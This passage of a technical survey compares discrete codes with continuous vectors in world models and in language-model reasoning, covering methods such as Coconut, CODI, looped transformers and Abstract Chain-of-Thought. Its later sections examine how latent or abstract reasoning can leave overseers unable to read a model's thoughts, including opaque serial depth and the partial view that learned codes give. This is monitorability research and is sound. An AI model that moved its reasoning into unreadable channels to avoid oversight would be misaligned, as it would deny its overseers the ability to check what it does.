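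Alonso and colleagues say small details matter most in the first three games in the table. They trained DIAMOND and IRIS on the same recordings and compared the frames each model generated. In IRIS's version of Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again. Only a few pixels changed, but an agent that trains on such frames gets contradictory signals about what to chase and what to avoid. They found no such errors in DIAMOND's frames. DIAMOND was also smaller and needed only 3 network passes per frame, compared with 16 for IRIS, so extra computing power doesn't explain the difference.

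Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, uses continuous states and is much larger, with two billion parameters. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes a test in which a person tried to play Minecraft inside the world model, which generated every frame. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The Dreamer 4 agent learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. In hour-long episodes of the real game, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time.

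Those figures can't be compared with DreamerV3's success in Minecraft, because DreamerV3 could practise in the game, received its inventory as data and used simplified crafting commands. The Dreamer 4 paper reports how a dozen design choices affected video quality, but none of the versions used discrete codes. The results therefore show that a continuous state can work very well at this scale, but they don't show that codes would have worked worse.

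Other recent designs also use vectors. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a video model for both prediction and planning, predicts continuous features of a video. *world2vec* (2026) includes a version that describes change with a differential equation, which requires a continuous state because it changes the state by small amounts. In tests with a simulated pendulum, its vectors accounted for 97% to 98% of the variation in the pendulum's physical state.

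### Why the results disagree

The evidence suggests that the loss function does little by itself to explain the mixed record, even though models with codes usually learn by classification and models with vectors by squared error. Meyer and colleagues got about the same accuracy when they tried squared error with one-hot codes, and Scannell and colleagues credit their extra gain to random draws. TD-MPC2, which has a continuous state, also uses classification to predict rewards.

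Whether a model has to rebuild its observations seems to matter more than whether its states are discrete or continuous. Scannell and colleagues replaced DreamerV3's codes with their own, and it still failed to learn the dog running and humanoid walking tasks. When they made DC-MPC rebuild its observations, it did worse on several tasks and learned nothing on some. They didn't adjust the weight of the added term, so a better-balanced version might do less harm. Even so, rebuilding observations probably explains much of DreamerV3's deficit against TD-MPC2, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the codes. On Atari, however, rebuilding observations helped. When Hafner and colleagues stopped image reconstruction from shaping DreamerV2's state, its score on their preferred measure fell from 0.25 to 0.01.

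Another possible explanation is that discrete codes handle uncertain futures better. A model trained with squared error tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Alonso and colleagues show this in the game Boxing, where a single denoising pass drew the unpredictable opponent as a blur between several positions, while three passes drew a sharp figure in one place. A continuous model can therefore commit to one outcome, but it needs more computation to do so.

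The ability to represent uncertainty doesn't explain the Minigrid results either. Meyer and colleagues gave all their models, including the continuous ones, an extra variable with 32 values for choosing among possible outcomes, and the discrete codes still did better. Scannell and colleagues found that random draws helped even in deterministic environments, so the draws may do something other than represent uncertainty.

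Discrete codes may also stop small errors from building up. If a model predicts 0.52 where 0.5 is correct and feeds that back in, the error can grow at every step. Rounding to the nearest allowed value removes it. Alonso and colleagues accept that codes have this advantage. Continuous models need other safeguards. DIAMOND's imagined Breakout games stayed stable for 1,000 steps, but only with a suitable training objective. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames so that the model learns to tolerate small flaws.

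The best explanation for DIAMOND's wins over IRIS is that it keeps more fine detail, but discrete models lose detail mainly because they use too few bits or spend them on the wrong things. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that using more codes recovers detail but takes more computation, and Δ-IRIS kept more detail than IRIS with fewer bits. Continuous models lose detail too, and in Dreamer 4's imagined Minecraft, inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time. DreamerV2, which uses discrete states, did poorly on Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect the reconstruction loss, which gives the model little reason to record something so small. A continuous state trained in the same way could have the same problem.

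### Where codes help and where they cost ability

Discrete codes help most in worlds that change in jumps, especially when the model is small, important events are rare in the data or the environment keeps changing. They also suit planners that search through possible states, because the planner can detect when two sequences of actions lead to exactly the same state and avoid exploring it twice. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) represents each state as a list of bits for this reason, and learns this representation without reconstructing images.

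In robot control, discrete codes don't seem to reduce ability if there are enough of them and they preserve the order of values. They may even help with the humanoid and the dog, although that finding comes mainly from one group's experiments.

Discrete codes can lose small visual details, and the harm is clearest when an agent sees the world through a camera or screen and its choices depend on a few pixels. Alonso and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must notice a distant traffic light or pedestrian. A designer can add codes until such details survive, but this takes more computation and gives up some of the compactness that made codes attractive. Large models may also benefit less from codes, since the advantage in Minigrid vanished as the prediction network grew.

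## What does a language model gain by reasoning in vectors instead of words?

The choice between codes and vectors affects how an agent's world model records its surroundings. It also affects how a language model reasons, because the model uses the tokens it writes as working memory. Several recent designs replace some of those tokens with vectors, or send a vector along with each token. They are meant to shorten reasoning and let a model follow several lines of thought at once.

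### Why long reasoning has to become text

In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, John cuts his grass from 4 inches to 2, the grass grows half an inch a month, and each cut costs $100. To find the yearly cost, a model has to work out that the grass grows 2 inches between cuts, which takes 4 months, so John cuts it 3 times a year and pays $300. Each calculation after the first uses the previous result.

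Suppose each calculation takes eight layers. A model with 24 layers can do the first three calculations in one forward pass before it runs out of layers. Their result, 3, is in the top layer's output, where lower layers can't read it. To continue, the model has to write "3" as a token, whose embedding enters at the first layer and passes through all 24 layers.

Adding layers would help with this problem, but there will always be others that need more steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits with few layers can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently, such as planning when actions have uncertain results.

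Each token fed back into a language model's first layer carries far fewer bits than the hidden state that produced it, and the top layer's output never enters the key-value cache. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the model must either write its intermediate results as tokens or recompute them for each new token.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) also argues that words are inefficient for reasoning. Most tokens in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet the model uses nearly the same amount of computation for each.

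### Coconut

Hao and colleagues' alternative is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. A special token after the question switches the model into a latent mode, where it uses its final hidden state, called a continuous thought, directly as the next input embedding. After a fixed number of these steps, a second special token switches the model back to writing text.

Training begins with ordinary written solutions. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning is left. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the thoughts don't have to encode the words they replaced, as long as they help the model predict that text.

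The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on GSM8K and two logic tests with made-up words. ProntoQA asks whether a statement is true given a list of facts. ProsQA supplies about 36 facts such as "every terpus is a brimpus", many of them false trails, and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. This table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets:

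| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25) | 98.8% (93) | 77.5% (49) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2) | 93.8% (3) | 76.7% (8) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8) | 99.8% (9) | 97.0% (14) |
| Coconut's training with pause tokens | 24.1% (2) | 100.0% (3) | 96.6% (8) |

The last row suggests that nearly all of Coconut's large gain on ProsQA came from the gradual removal of written steps, not from reasoning in vectors. The version in that row replaced the continuous thoughts with identical "pause" tokens, so the model had extra positions to compute in but fed no hidden state back. It did almost as well as Coconut.

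On GSM8K, feeding back the hidden state did improve accuracy. Coconut scored 10 points higher than the version with pause tokens, though about 9 points lower than written reasoning. It took 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for written reasoning. The gradual training was essential here too, since a model that skipped straight to the last stage scored only 14.4%.

### CODI

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's shortfall to its many training stages, because whatever the model forgets in one stage causes errors in the next. CODI instead trains one network on two tasks in a single stage. The teacher task is to write out the reasoning and then the answer, and the student task is to produce six continuous thoughts and then the answer.

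Both tasks end with the words "The answer is:". The teacher's activations at the colon reflect all the written reasoning before it. Training pushes the student's activations at the colon, in every layer, towards the teacher's. This is a form of distillation, training one model to imitate another. Without this distillation, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Leaving the last written step in the teacher's text also lowered accuracy, to 31.7%, probably because the teacher could then copy the answer from that step.

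With GPT-2, CODI almost matched the accuracy of written reasoning (43.7% against 44.1%) and was about 2.7 times as fast. It used 8 tokens, including the two special tokens around the thoughts, instead of 25. With the larger Llama-3.2-1B, it fell further behind, at 55.6% against 61.6%.

The written solutions in that comparison were bare equations, which are already short. When Shen and colleagues used full-sentence solutions, which averaged 62 to 69 tokens, CODI's speedup over written reasoning rose to 5.9 times with GPT-2. CODI was also slightly more accurate than written reasoning with GPT-2, but 4.4 points less accurate with Llama. Its accuracy peaked at six continuous thoughts.

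### Soft tokens

A soft token is a weighted mixture of word embeddings. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 60%, "Lyon" 30% and "Nice" 10%, the next input is

0.6 × e(Paris) + 0.3 × e(Lyon) + 0.1 × e(Nice)

where e is the embedding of each word. An ordinary model would continue with e(Paris) alone. A method called Soft Thinking builds such mixtures in existing models without any training. According to Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, its designers reported a slight improvement over written reasoning on maths benchmarks. A later method trains a model to use continuous thoughts through reinforcement learning, and its results on maths are comparable to those of written reasoning.

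Soft tokens are more restricted than Coconut's thoughts because they always lie between the embeddings of real words. Abstract Chain-of-Thought instead adds new symbols to the vocabulary, which keeps the reasoning discrete.

### Recurrent depth

A model with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. If some layers run once and the others run T times, its effective depth is

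fixed layers + T × looped layers

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*). If the 24-layer model in the grass problem ran its layers twice, it could do all four calculations before writing a word. Looping adds no parameters, but each loop takes more computation. A looped model still writes a token at the end of the last loop, and only that token returns to the first layer for the next step.

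Huginn is a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats only its middle layers. It is a base model, pre-trained on general text but not further trained to follow instructions. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) credits Huginn with showing that latent reasoning can emerge without task-specific training. But Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested it on GSM8K and found its reasoning too weak for their main experiments.

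Ouro reasons better, but running it for six or eight loops instead of the usual four left its accuracy about the same on most of the tasks tested. More loops don't automatically help a model that has learned to work with fewer.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps writing ordinary text but also feeds its final hidden state back at every step. Wang, Cai and colleagues combine the two in a gate:

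next input = (W_H × hidden state) ⊙ σ(W_G × token embedding)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much of each entry of the transformed hidden state is kept. The two extra multiplications add less than 1% to the computation for each token.

Feedback makes training harder. An ordinary transformer processes every position of a training text at once, because all the tokens are known in advance. With feedback, the input at position 500 depends on the hidden state from position 499, which the model must compute first. The researchers get around this by running the text through the model several times. The first pass uses plain tokens. For the second, they shift every final hidden state one position to the right and combine it with the token there, and the model again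 processes all positions at once. Three passes let information travel through two feedback steps. To save computation, they used a single pass for the first 75% of training.

The models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The table shows their percentage scores on two maths tests and two programming tests after instruction tuning. The full-bandwidth model is the version that took 1.5 times as much computation to train as a standard model on the same text.

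| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400 billion tokens | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback off | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback on | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 41.4 |
| The same, processing the prompt twice | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

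The second and third rows use the same weights, so comparing them gives the cleanest measure of what the vector adds while the model writes. The gain is between 0.7 and 3.6 points. With the prompt processed twice, the full-bandwidth model beat the standard model trained on a trillion tokens in three of the four tests. Training the full-bandwidth model took as much computation as training a standard model on 600 billion tokens, so a standard model trained on that many tokens would have been a fairer comparison than the one trained on 400 billion.

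Feedback often shortened the written reasoning too, but mainly before instruction tuning and when the prompt contained no worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to write out its reasoning in full again from the tuning data, which came from models that reason fully in text.

### How one vector can hold several branches

The most ambitious claim for continuous reasoning is that a model can explore several possibilities at once, which researchers call superposition. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can work for graph reachability, the problem of finding which places you can reach by following one-way links.

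Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→G and F→H, and the question is whether A leads to G or to H. A model that writes one node at a time has to choose between B and C. If it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back. It could list every branch in words, but that takes a token for each node.

In the proof, each continuous thought is instead the sum of the embeddings of every node reached so far, rescaled to length 1:

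thought after c steps = (1/√n_c) × (sum of the embeddings of the n_c nodes within c steps of A)

| Step | Nodes in the thought | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, G | 0.41 |

A two-layer transformer can carry out these steps. Its first layer copies the start and end of each link into one place, and its second layer compares the current thought with the start of every link. At step 1 the thought contains B and C, so the model attends to B→D and C→E and adds D and E. It doesn't use E→G because E isn't in the thought yet. A feedforward block then removes small amounts of noise and makes the weights equal. To answer, the model compares the last thought with both candidates. G scores 0.41 and H scores 0, so the model picks G.

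The theorem is that one fixed set of weights solves every such problem up to a maximum size if the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter, the distance between the two nodes furthest apart. It assumes that every node has its own token, that exactly one of the two candidates is reachable, and that all token embeddings are at right angles to each other. The last assumption requires vectors with at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. Real models have vocabularies many times larger than their vectors, so their embeddings can't all be at right angles.

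The proof also doesn't establish that reasoning in words is worse. The best known method for written reasoning takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes, but nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many. The theorem doesn't show that training would find these weights, either. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up, studies that question on the same graph problem.

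### Do trained models search this way?

Small models trained from scratch seem to benefit from reasoning in vectors. Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts on a version of ProsQA, and it solved nearly every problem. A two-layer model that reasoned in words solved about 75%, and a 12-layer one solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The continuous thoughts were most similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes, as the theory predicts. They also favoured nodes on the correct path over those on other branches.

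The evidence is weaker for models that first learned from text. Hao and colleagues interrupted their fine-tuned GPT-2 after each continuous thought and looked at which word it would write next. In one problem, the most likely option after the first thought had a probability of only 33%, and after the second thought the model gave a probability of 87% to a concept from a different branch. They concluded that the model was searching several branches in parallel.

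However, a model can represent alternatives without needing them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained their own Coconut version of GPT-2 on ProsQA and then removed the continuous thoughts. Its accuracy stayed at 99.0%. The final answer was already the leading candidate before the first thought, so the model had apparently found a shortcut and solved the problem while processing the question. Three larger models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, lost at most 1 point of accuracy. These results fit the success of pause tokens in the original experiment.

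A two-layer model trained from scratch had an accuracy of 94.5% with the thoughts and 13.8% without them. Such models also showed signs of holding several possible next steps at once. Making their vectors wider helped much more than adding layers, which makes sense if those steps have to share one vector.

Other training methods may do better. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that its latent reasoner spread its evidence over roughly three or four solution paths on maths problems. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that Coconut and CODI gained nothing from training on several valid solutions to each problem. If these two methods relied on parallel search, one might expect the extra solutions to help.

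### Why soft tokens collapse

Soft tokens do worst, even though they are built as mixtures. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Soft Thinking on the reasoning model QwQ-32B. When they replaced a soft token with its most probable word, the model's internal vectors hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. One reason is that the model usually gave nearly all the probability to one word, so there was little to mix. When the probability was more spread out, it was often split between prepositions or punctuation marks.

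Models don't preserve even well-balanced mixtures. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, made vectors from words with obvious colours, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked models what colour the result was. A model that preserved the mixture would answer "red" with a probability of 50%, but the average was 99.5%.

Backour then measured how well eight models preserve mixtures of two words, on a scale where 1 means perfectly and 0 means the model replaces the mixture with its larger component. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.63, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.13. Copies of the larger model with random weights averaged 0.61, so training caused most of the damage. Larger models were generally worse at preserving mixtures.

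Feeding the output back would cause trouble even in a network that preserved mixtures perfectly. Let u describe the balance between two words, from −1 (all the second word) through 0 (equal) to 1 (all the first). If neither word has a general advantage, the balance changes at each step according to

u_next = tanh(L × u / 2)

where L measures how differently the model would continue after each word. Suppose the mixture starts at 60% and 40%, so that u is 0.2. If L is 4, the first word's share grows to 69%, 82%, 93% and then 97%. If L is 1, the share shrinks to 55%, then 52%, and approaches 50% whatever the starting mixture was. Above a threshold of 2 the larger component takes over, and below it the model loses track of which component was larger. In the two models that Backour tracked over 50 steps, L was mostly above 2.

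### What continuous reasoning costs

The main drawback is slower training. Coconut needs a separate forward pass for every continuous thought, plus one for the remaining text, and must run them one after another. The full-bandwidth transformer limits the number of passes but can't avoid them. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) presents a method that keeps training fully parallel. An existing language model supplies a state for every token in advance, and the new model learns to predict the next state as well as the next token. When the new model generates text, it feeds back its own predicted states instead of the supplied ones.

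Feedback can also make a model unstable. When Hao and colleagues replaced each written step with three continuous thoughts instead of two, the loss spiked and accuracy fell slightly. Wang and colleagues found that a full-bandwidth model trained with at most two passes broke down when the feedback ran longer. Training with three passes on 3% of the batches kept it stable.

A full-bandwidth transformer also complicates reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason. This training often requires the probability that the current model would have written a text produced by an earlier version. A standard transformer can compute this in one parallel pass, but a full-bandwidth transformer has to recreate its hidden states one token at a time or approximate them. On four maths solutions, approximating them with three parallel passes gave the same most likely next token as the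 exact method at 99.88% of positions. Wang and colleagues haven't yet tried reinforcement learning with their model.

CODI has another disadvantage, which single-attempt accuracy doesn't show. A model that reasons in words samples them randomly, so it can solve a problem ten times and choose the most common answer. CODI always produces the same thoughts for the same question, so it can't improve its answers this way without added randomness.

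### How large is the advantage at scale?

Coconut raised GPT-2's score on GSM8K by 17.6 points over answering without reasoning. The gain was 5.7 points with Llama 3.2-3B (from 26.0% to 31.7%) and only 1.4 with Llama 3-8B (from 42.2% to 43.6%). The Llama models had half as many continuous thoughts per step and less training, so size may not be the only reason for their smaller gains. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to switch to reasoning in vectors because they have learned so much from text. They didn't compare Coconut with written reasoning on the Llama models, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer.

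Other researchers have reproduced both Coconut and CODI on Qwen3-4B, still a small model by current standards (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). The full-bandwidth transformer has the best evidence of a practical benefit, because it improved a model that could already reason in words. The gain was a few points at 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues expect larger models to gain more because their top layers contain richer information, but they haven't tested this.

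None of these studies trained a continuous-reasoning model larger than 8 billion parameters, and it isn't publicly known whether the leading companies have done so. Some outsiders have speculated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops its layers. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist responded to concerns about Astra by saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

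## Can people read the codes that a network learns?

Besides words and vectors, a network can carry its state in codes that it has learned, and a program can log these codes exactly. The log is useful to a human reader only if each code has a consistent meaning that someone can discover. Some experiments have found many such codes and others very few, depending largely on what the codes were trained to do.

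### Finding out what a code means

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues retrained language models with codebooks, which provided the best early evidence that people can read codes. To interpret a code, they collected passages in which it was active and looked for what the passages had in common. If a code was active near "candle", "matches" and "lighters", it was probably related to fire. They could then switch the code on while the model was writing and see whether it wrote about fire. Both steps are harder with a neuron (a single number in an activation vector), because a neuron is always active to some degree and often responds to several unrelated things.

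They first tried this on their 100-state machine, where they knew what the network had to track. The machine produces strings of two-digit states, such as 18-00-39, and only ten states can follow each one. In the last three of the network's four layers, the researchers found codes for particular states, such as one that was active on the 0 of state 40. Other codes stood for a state together with the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations but only 128 neurons in each of these layers, so each combination couldn't have had its own neuron.

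When one of the state codes was active, the matching state was present 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neuron, the figure was 70.5%. The swapping experiment described earlier shows that the codes also affected what the network did. But in the later layers, a single code often covered several states, usually ones with similar successors, and some codes followed no pattern that the researchers could see.

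In a model trained on Wikipedia, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months that follow a preposition, names starting with B, years in the 2000s and units of area. A smaller model trained on children's stories had codes for fighting, fire and negative emotions. The codes weren't always active where a reader would expect. One code for fighting was active on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. The researchers suspect that the network stores information on nearby words and retrieves it later.

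They also steered the models by switching on codes for a topic at every word. The Wikipedia model used eight codes at a time in each attention head. The researchers replaced either one or all eight of them with the topic's code, in every head that had such a code. This table shows the percentage of generated texts that mentioned the topic:

| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
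|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The unsteered model continued "The war was fought" with an account of 1914. With the football codes on, it wrote about the summer of 1946 and an American football league. The scoring was crude, because a program only looked for keywords and counted any text with the word "game" as about video games. But the effect is too large for the crude scoring to fully explain it.

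It is less clear how many of the codes people can read. When the researchers compared codes with neurons on real text, the codes were over 30% more precise on average. But they had picked codes that already seemed to have simple meanings, which they acknowledge may have favoured the codes. The retrained Wikipedia model also predicted text less accurately than the original and generated it at about half the speed, even with a fast method of searching the codebooks.

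### Codebooks for models that already exist

Later researchers have mostly avoided these drawbacks by fitting a codebook to a language model's activations without changing the model. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, assign each word's activation in a lower layer to a code, then train a separate network to predict a higher layer's activations with the help of the codes. A more common tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Garg and colleagues object that one concept can be spread over several of those directions, whereas their method gives each word a single code.

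In one test, 14 people guessed whether a model had judged a film review to be positive or negative. They saw only a word cloud of the words that shared a code with the review's most influential word, not the review itself. They guessed the model's judgement correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% when the word clouds came from an older clustering method. With only two possible answers, 54% is hardly better than chance. People clearly learned something from the codes, though the test used just 19 reviews and a very simple question.

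Other results were mixed. Garg and colleagues removed the direction of the most influential word's code from the activations and measured how much a probe's accuracy fell. Their method caused the largest drop in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, which was more combinations than any rival method. With RoBERTa, a small older model, removing the code lowered accuracy on film reviews by 93%. With Llama-2-7B, the largest model they tested, accuracy on the three datasets fell by 13%, 6% and 2%.

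*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) takes a similar approach and describes each code by the words that a frozen model's activations assign to it. Such codebooks may help people study a model, but the model still runs on vectors. The codes need not contain the information that matters, so an overseer gets a partial description of a continuous state.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with built-in codebooks. The model averages the vectors of several neighbouring tokens into one "concept", cuts the result into segments and gives each segment its own small codebook. With 10 segments of 100 codes each, people would have 1,000 codes to interpret, but there would be 100^10 possible concepts. The model then predicts the next concept as a weighted mixture of codes, so the vector it passes on is continuous again.

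### Two game-playing agents with opposite results

Eaton and colleagues noticed that many researchers had suggested vector quantization makes networks interpretable, but few had measured whether it does. They trained the IRIS agent to play the survival game Crafter and recorded 127,434 steps over 714 episodes. They used Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to estimate which parts of an image mattered most, to make a heatmap for every code in every frame.

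The researchers discarded the heatmaps that were blank, about 90% of the total, which left 205,231 heatmaps covering 477 of the 512 codes. They cut out the part of the game image that each heatmap highlighted and used an image-recognition network to measure how similar the cut-outs for each code were. For most codes, the cut-outs were hardly more similar than ones chosen at random. One code consistently went with the numbers in the agent's inventory, and a few others went with stone, grass or water, though even these had exceptions.

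The researchers also checked whether pairs of codes had clearer meanings than single ones. Two pairs looked very consistent, but each appeared in only about 0.1% of frames, and every example of one pair came from a single episode.

Eaton and colleagues blame the way IRIS learns its codes. The codes are trained jointly to reconstruct the whole image, so no code has to represent a single object. The encoder is also deep enough that the vector at each position contains information from the entire image. The code for a patch of water may therefore depend on what is elsewhere on the screen.

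This is good evidence that discrete codes needn't be readable, but the study may underestimate how many of them are. Grad-CAM gave no information for nine out of ten uses of a code, and a blank heatmap doesn't mean the code was meaningless. The image-recognition network was trained on photographs, so it may work poorly on small pieces of a video game. A code's heatmaps also tended to highlight the same area of the screen. If some codes partly stand for positions, comparing the contents of the cut-outs would not reveal this. The researchers also tested only one kind of agent in one game.

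In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) got a much better result with an agent that has only eight codes, each covering the agent's whole situation instead of a patch of the image. In the game Ninja, one code meant the agent was walking along a ledge and about to jump to a higher one, and another meant it was approaching the goal at the right-hand edge. Fifteen people watched clips grouped by code and rated three statements, including one that the clips for each code showed the same skill. The average ratings ranged from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. Adding the codes had little effect on the agent's game scores.

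The codes also helped explain a mistake. In one episode, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time while its code stayed on "approaching the goal", although no goal was in sight. The researchers concluded that the agent was responding to the wall on the right rather than the goal.

These eight codes don't have to rebuild an image, which fits Eaton and colleagues' explanation of why the IRIS codes are hard to read. But eight codes are much easier to name than 512, and the raters could see the researchers' descriptions, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The agent's decisions also depend on a continuous state, so its codes have the same bypass problem as DreamerV3's.

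### A language model with a private vocabulary

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained language models to reason in discrete symbols with no assigned meaning. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 new tokens to the model's vocabulary, with names like A, B and AC. The model must write a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before it answers a question. In one illustration, a solution written in words takes eight steps to find the distance between two towns from a car's speeds and total travel time. The abstract version is a string of tokens beginning C, AE, F, A, followed by the answer, 120 km.

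The new tokens start with random embeddings, so at first they are useless to the model. A warm-up phase fixes this by repeating two steps three times:

1. The model trains on a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The abstract tokens can draw on the written solution but the answer can't, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the abstract tokens. In the first round these tokens are random.
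2. The written solution disappears. The model produces abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on those tokens followed by the correct answer.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model generates several abstract sequences for each question, another language model scores the results, and training makes the better attempts more likely. On the maths test MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored highest with both phases, at 90.8%. It scored 88.0% with only the warm-up and 82.0% with only reinforcement learning, slightly below the 82.4% it scored with neither.

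This table compares the method with written reasoning that also went through reinforcement learning, using the same model. It gives the scores, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets, including the answer:

| Test | Written reasoning | Abstract tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 92.6 (1,671) | 90.8 (144) |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 58.4 (496) | 60.8 (225) |
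| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 51.5 (1,382) | 50.5 (174) |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 25.6 (9,343) | 24.4 (3,438) |

The abstract version used 11.6 times fewer tokens on MATH-500 and scored less than two points lower. On AIME it used only 2.7 times fewer. Because the model can write at most 128 abstract tokens, well over 3,000 of its tokens on AIME must have been ordinary text, so it probably still did much of its reasoning in words. The researchers switched off the models' built-in "thinking mode" for these comparisons, so the results don't show whether abstract tokens could match the longest written reasoning.

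The model seems to use the abstract tokens for something. Shuffling them lowered its MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order matters, and giving it meaningless pause tokens instead lowered the score to 78.6%. A few tokens are very common and most are rare, as with words in a human language, and Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned a "reasoning language". That pattern is weak evidence of meaning, because Tamkin and colleagues also found it in their codes, including codes that nobody could interpret.

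Each abstract token is one of 64 symbols and can carry at most 6 bits, so the longest abstract sequence holds at most 768 bits. Just 47 ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry more. Abstract Chain-of-Thought is discrete and has low bandwidth, yet an overseer who reads C, AE, F, A learns nothing about the car. Ramji and colleagues suggest that the tokens could become a new way to monitor reasoning, and someone could look for their meanings as Tamkin and colleagues did. Even a complete dictionary might not capture everything that affects the answer, because the model also uses the vectors it saved at each token's position.

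Other methods keep the codes connected to text. *Token Assorted* (2025) replaces the first part of a written solution with learned codes, one for every 16 tokens, and leaves the rest in words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the written reasoning into an image, compresses the image into codes and trains a decoder to recover the original text from them. A language model then learns to reason in these codes, which are up to 20 times shorter than the text.

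During reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues also reward the model if a second model can find the right answer from the decoded text. This encourages codes that decode into a useful solution, but it doesn't guarantee that the model followed that solution, because a decoder that has learned to write good solutions could add steps that the codes never contained.

### Why ordinary words stay readable

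A word, like an abstract token, is a numbered entry in a list, and its embedding starts out random. Pre-training on text written by people gives the word, but not the abstract token, a meaning that people recognize. A model can predict such text well only if it uses "valve" roughly as people do, and the word usually keeps that meaning when the model later writes it in its own reasoning.

Sheffield and colleagues turned this idea into a test of whether a model's outputs are natural-language-rooted. There are three main criteria:

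- The model must have learned from pre-training to produce human-understandable material at that point. This can be code, images or audio as well as prose.
- Developers must not have added new kinds of output. Virtually every token must have got its meaning in pre-training, apart from markers with a defined purpose, such as the one that ends a text.
- Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data. For example, they must not have trained it to use English words as a code for its own activations.

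They also state a fourth condition that follows from the others: training must not send gradients back through the tokens as if they were adjustable vectors. Such gradients would push the tokens towards whatever helps the next layer, whether or not a person could understand it.

Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a discrete method, fails the second criterion because its 64 tokens are new. Coconut, a continuous method, also fails because it adds vectors to the possible outputs. The test therefore puts both methods in the same group, separate from ordinary text.

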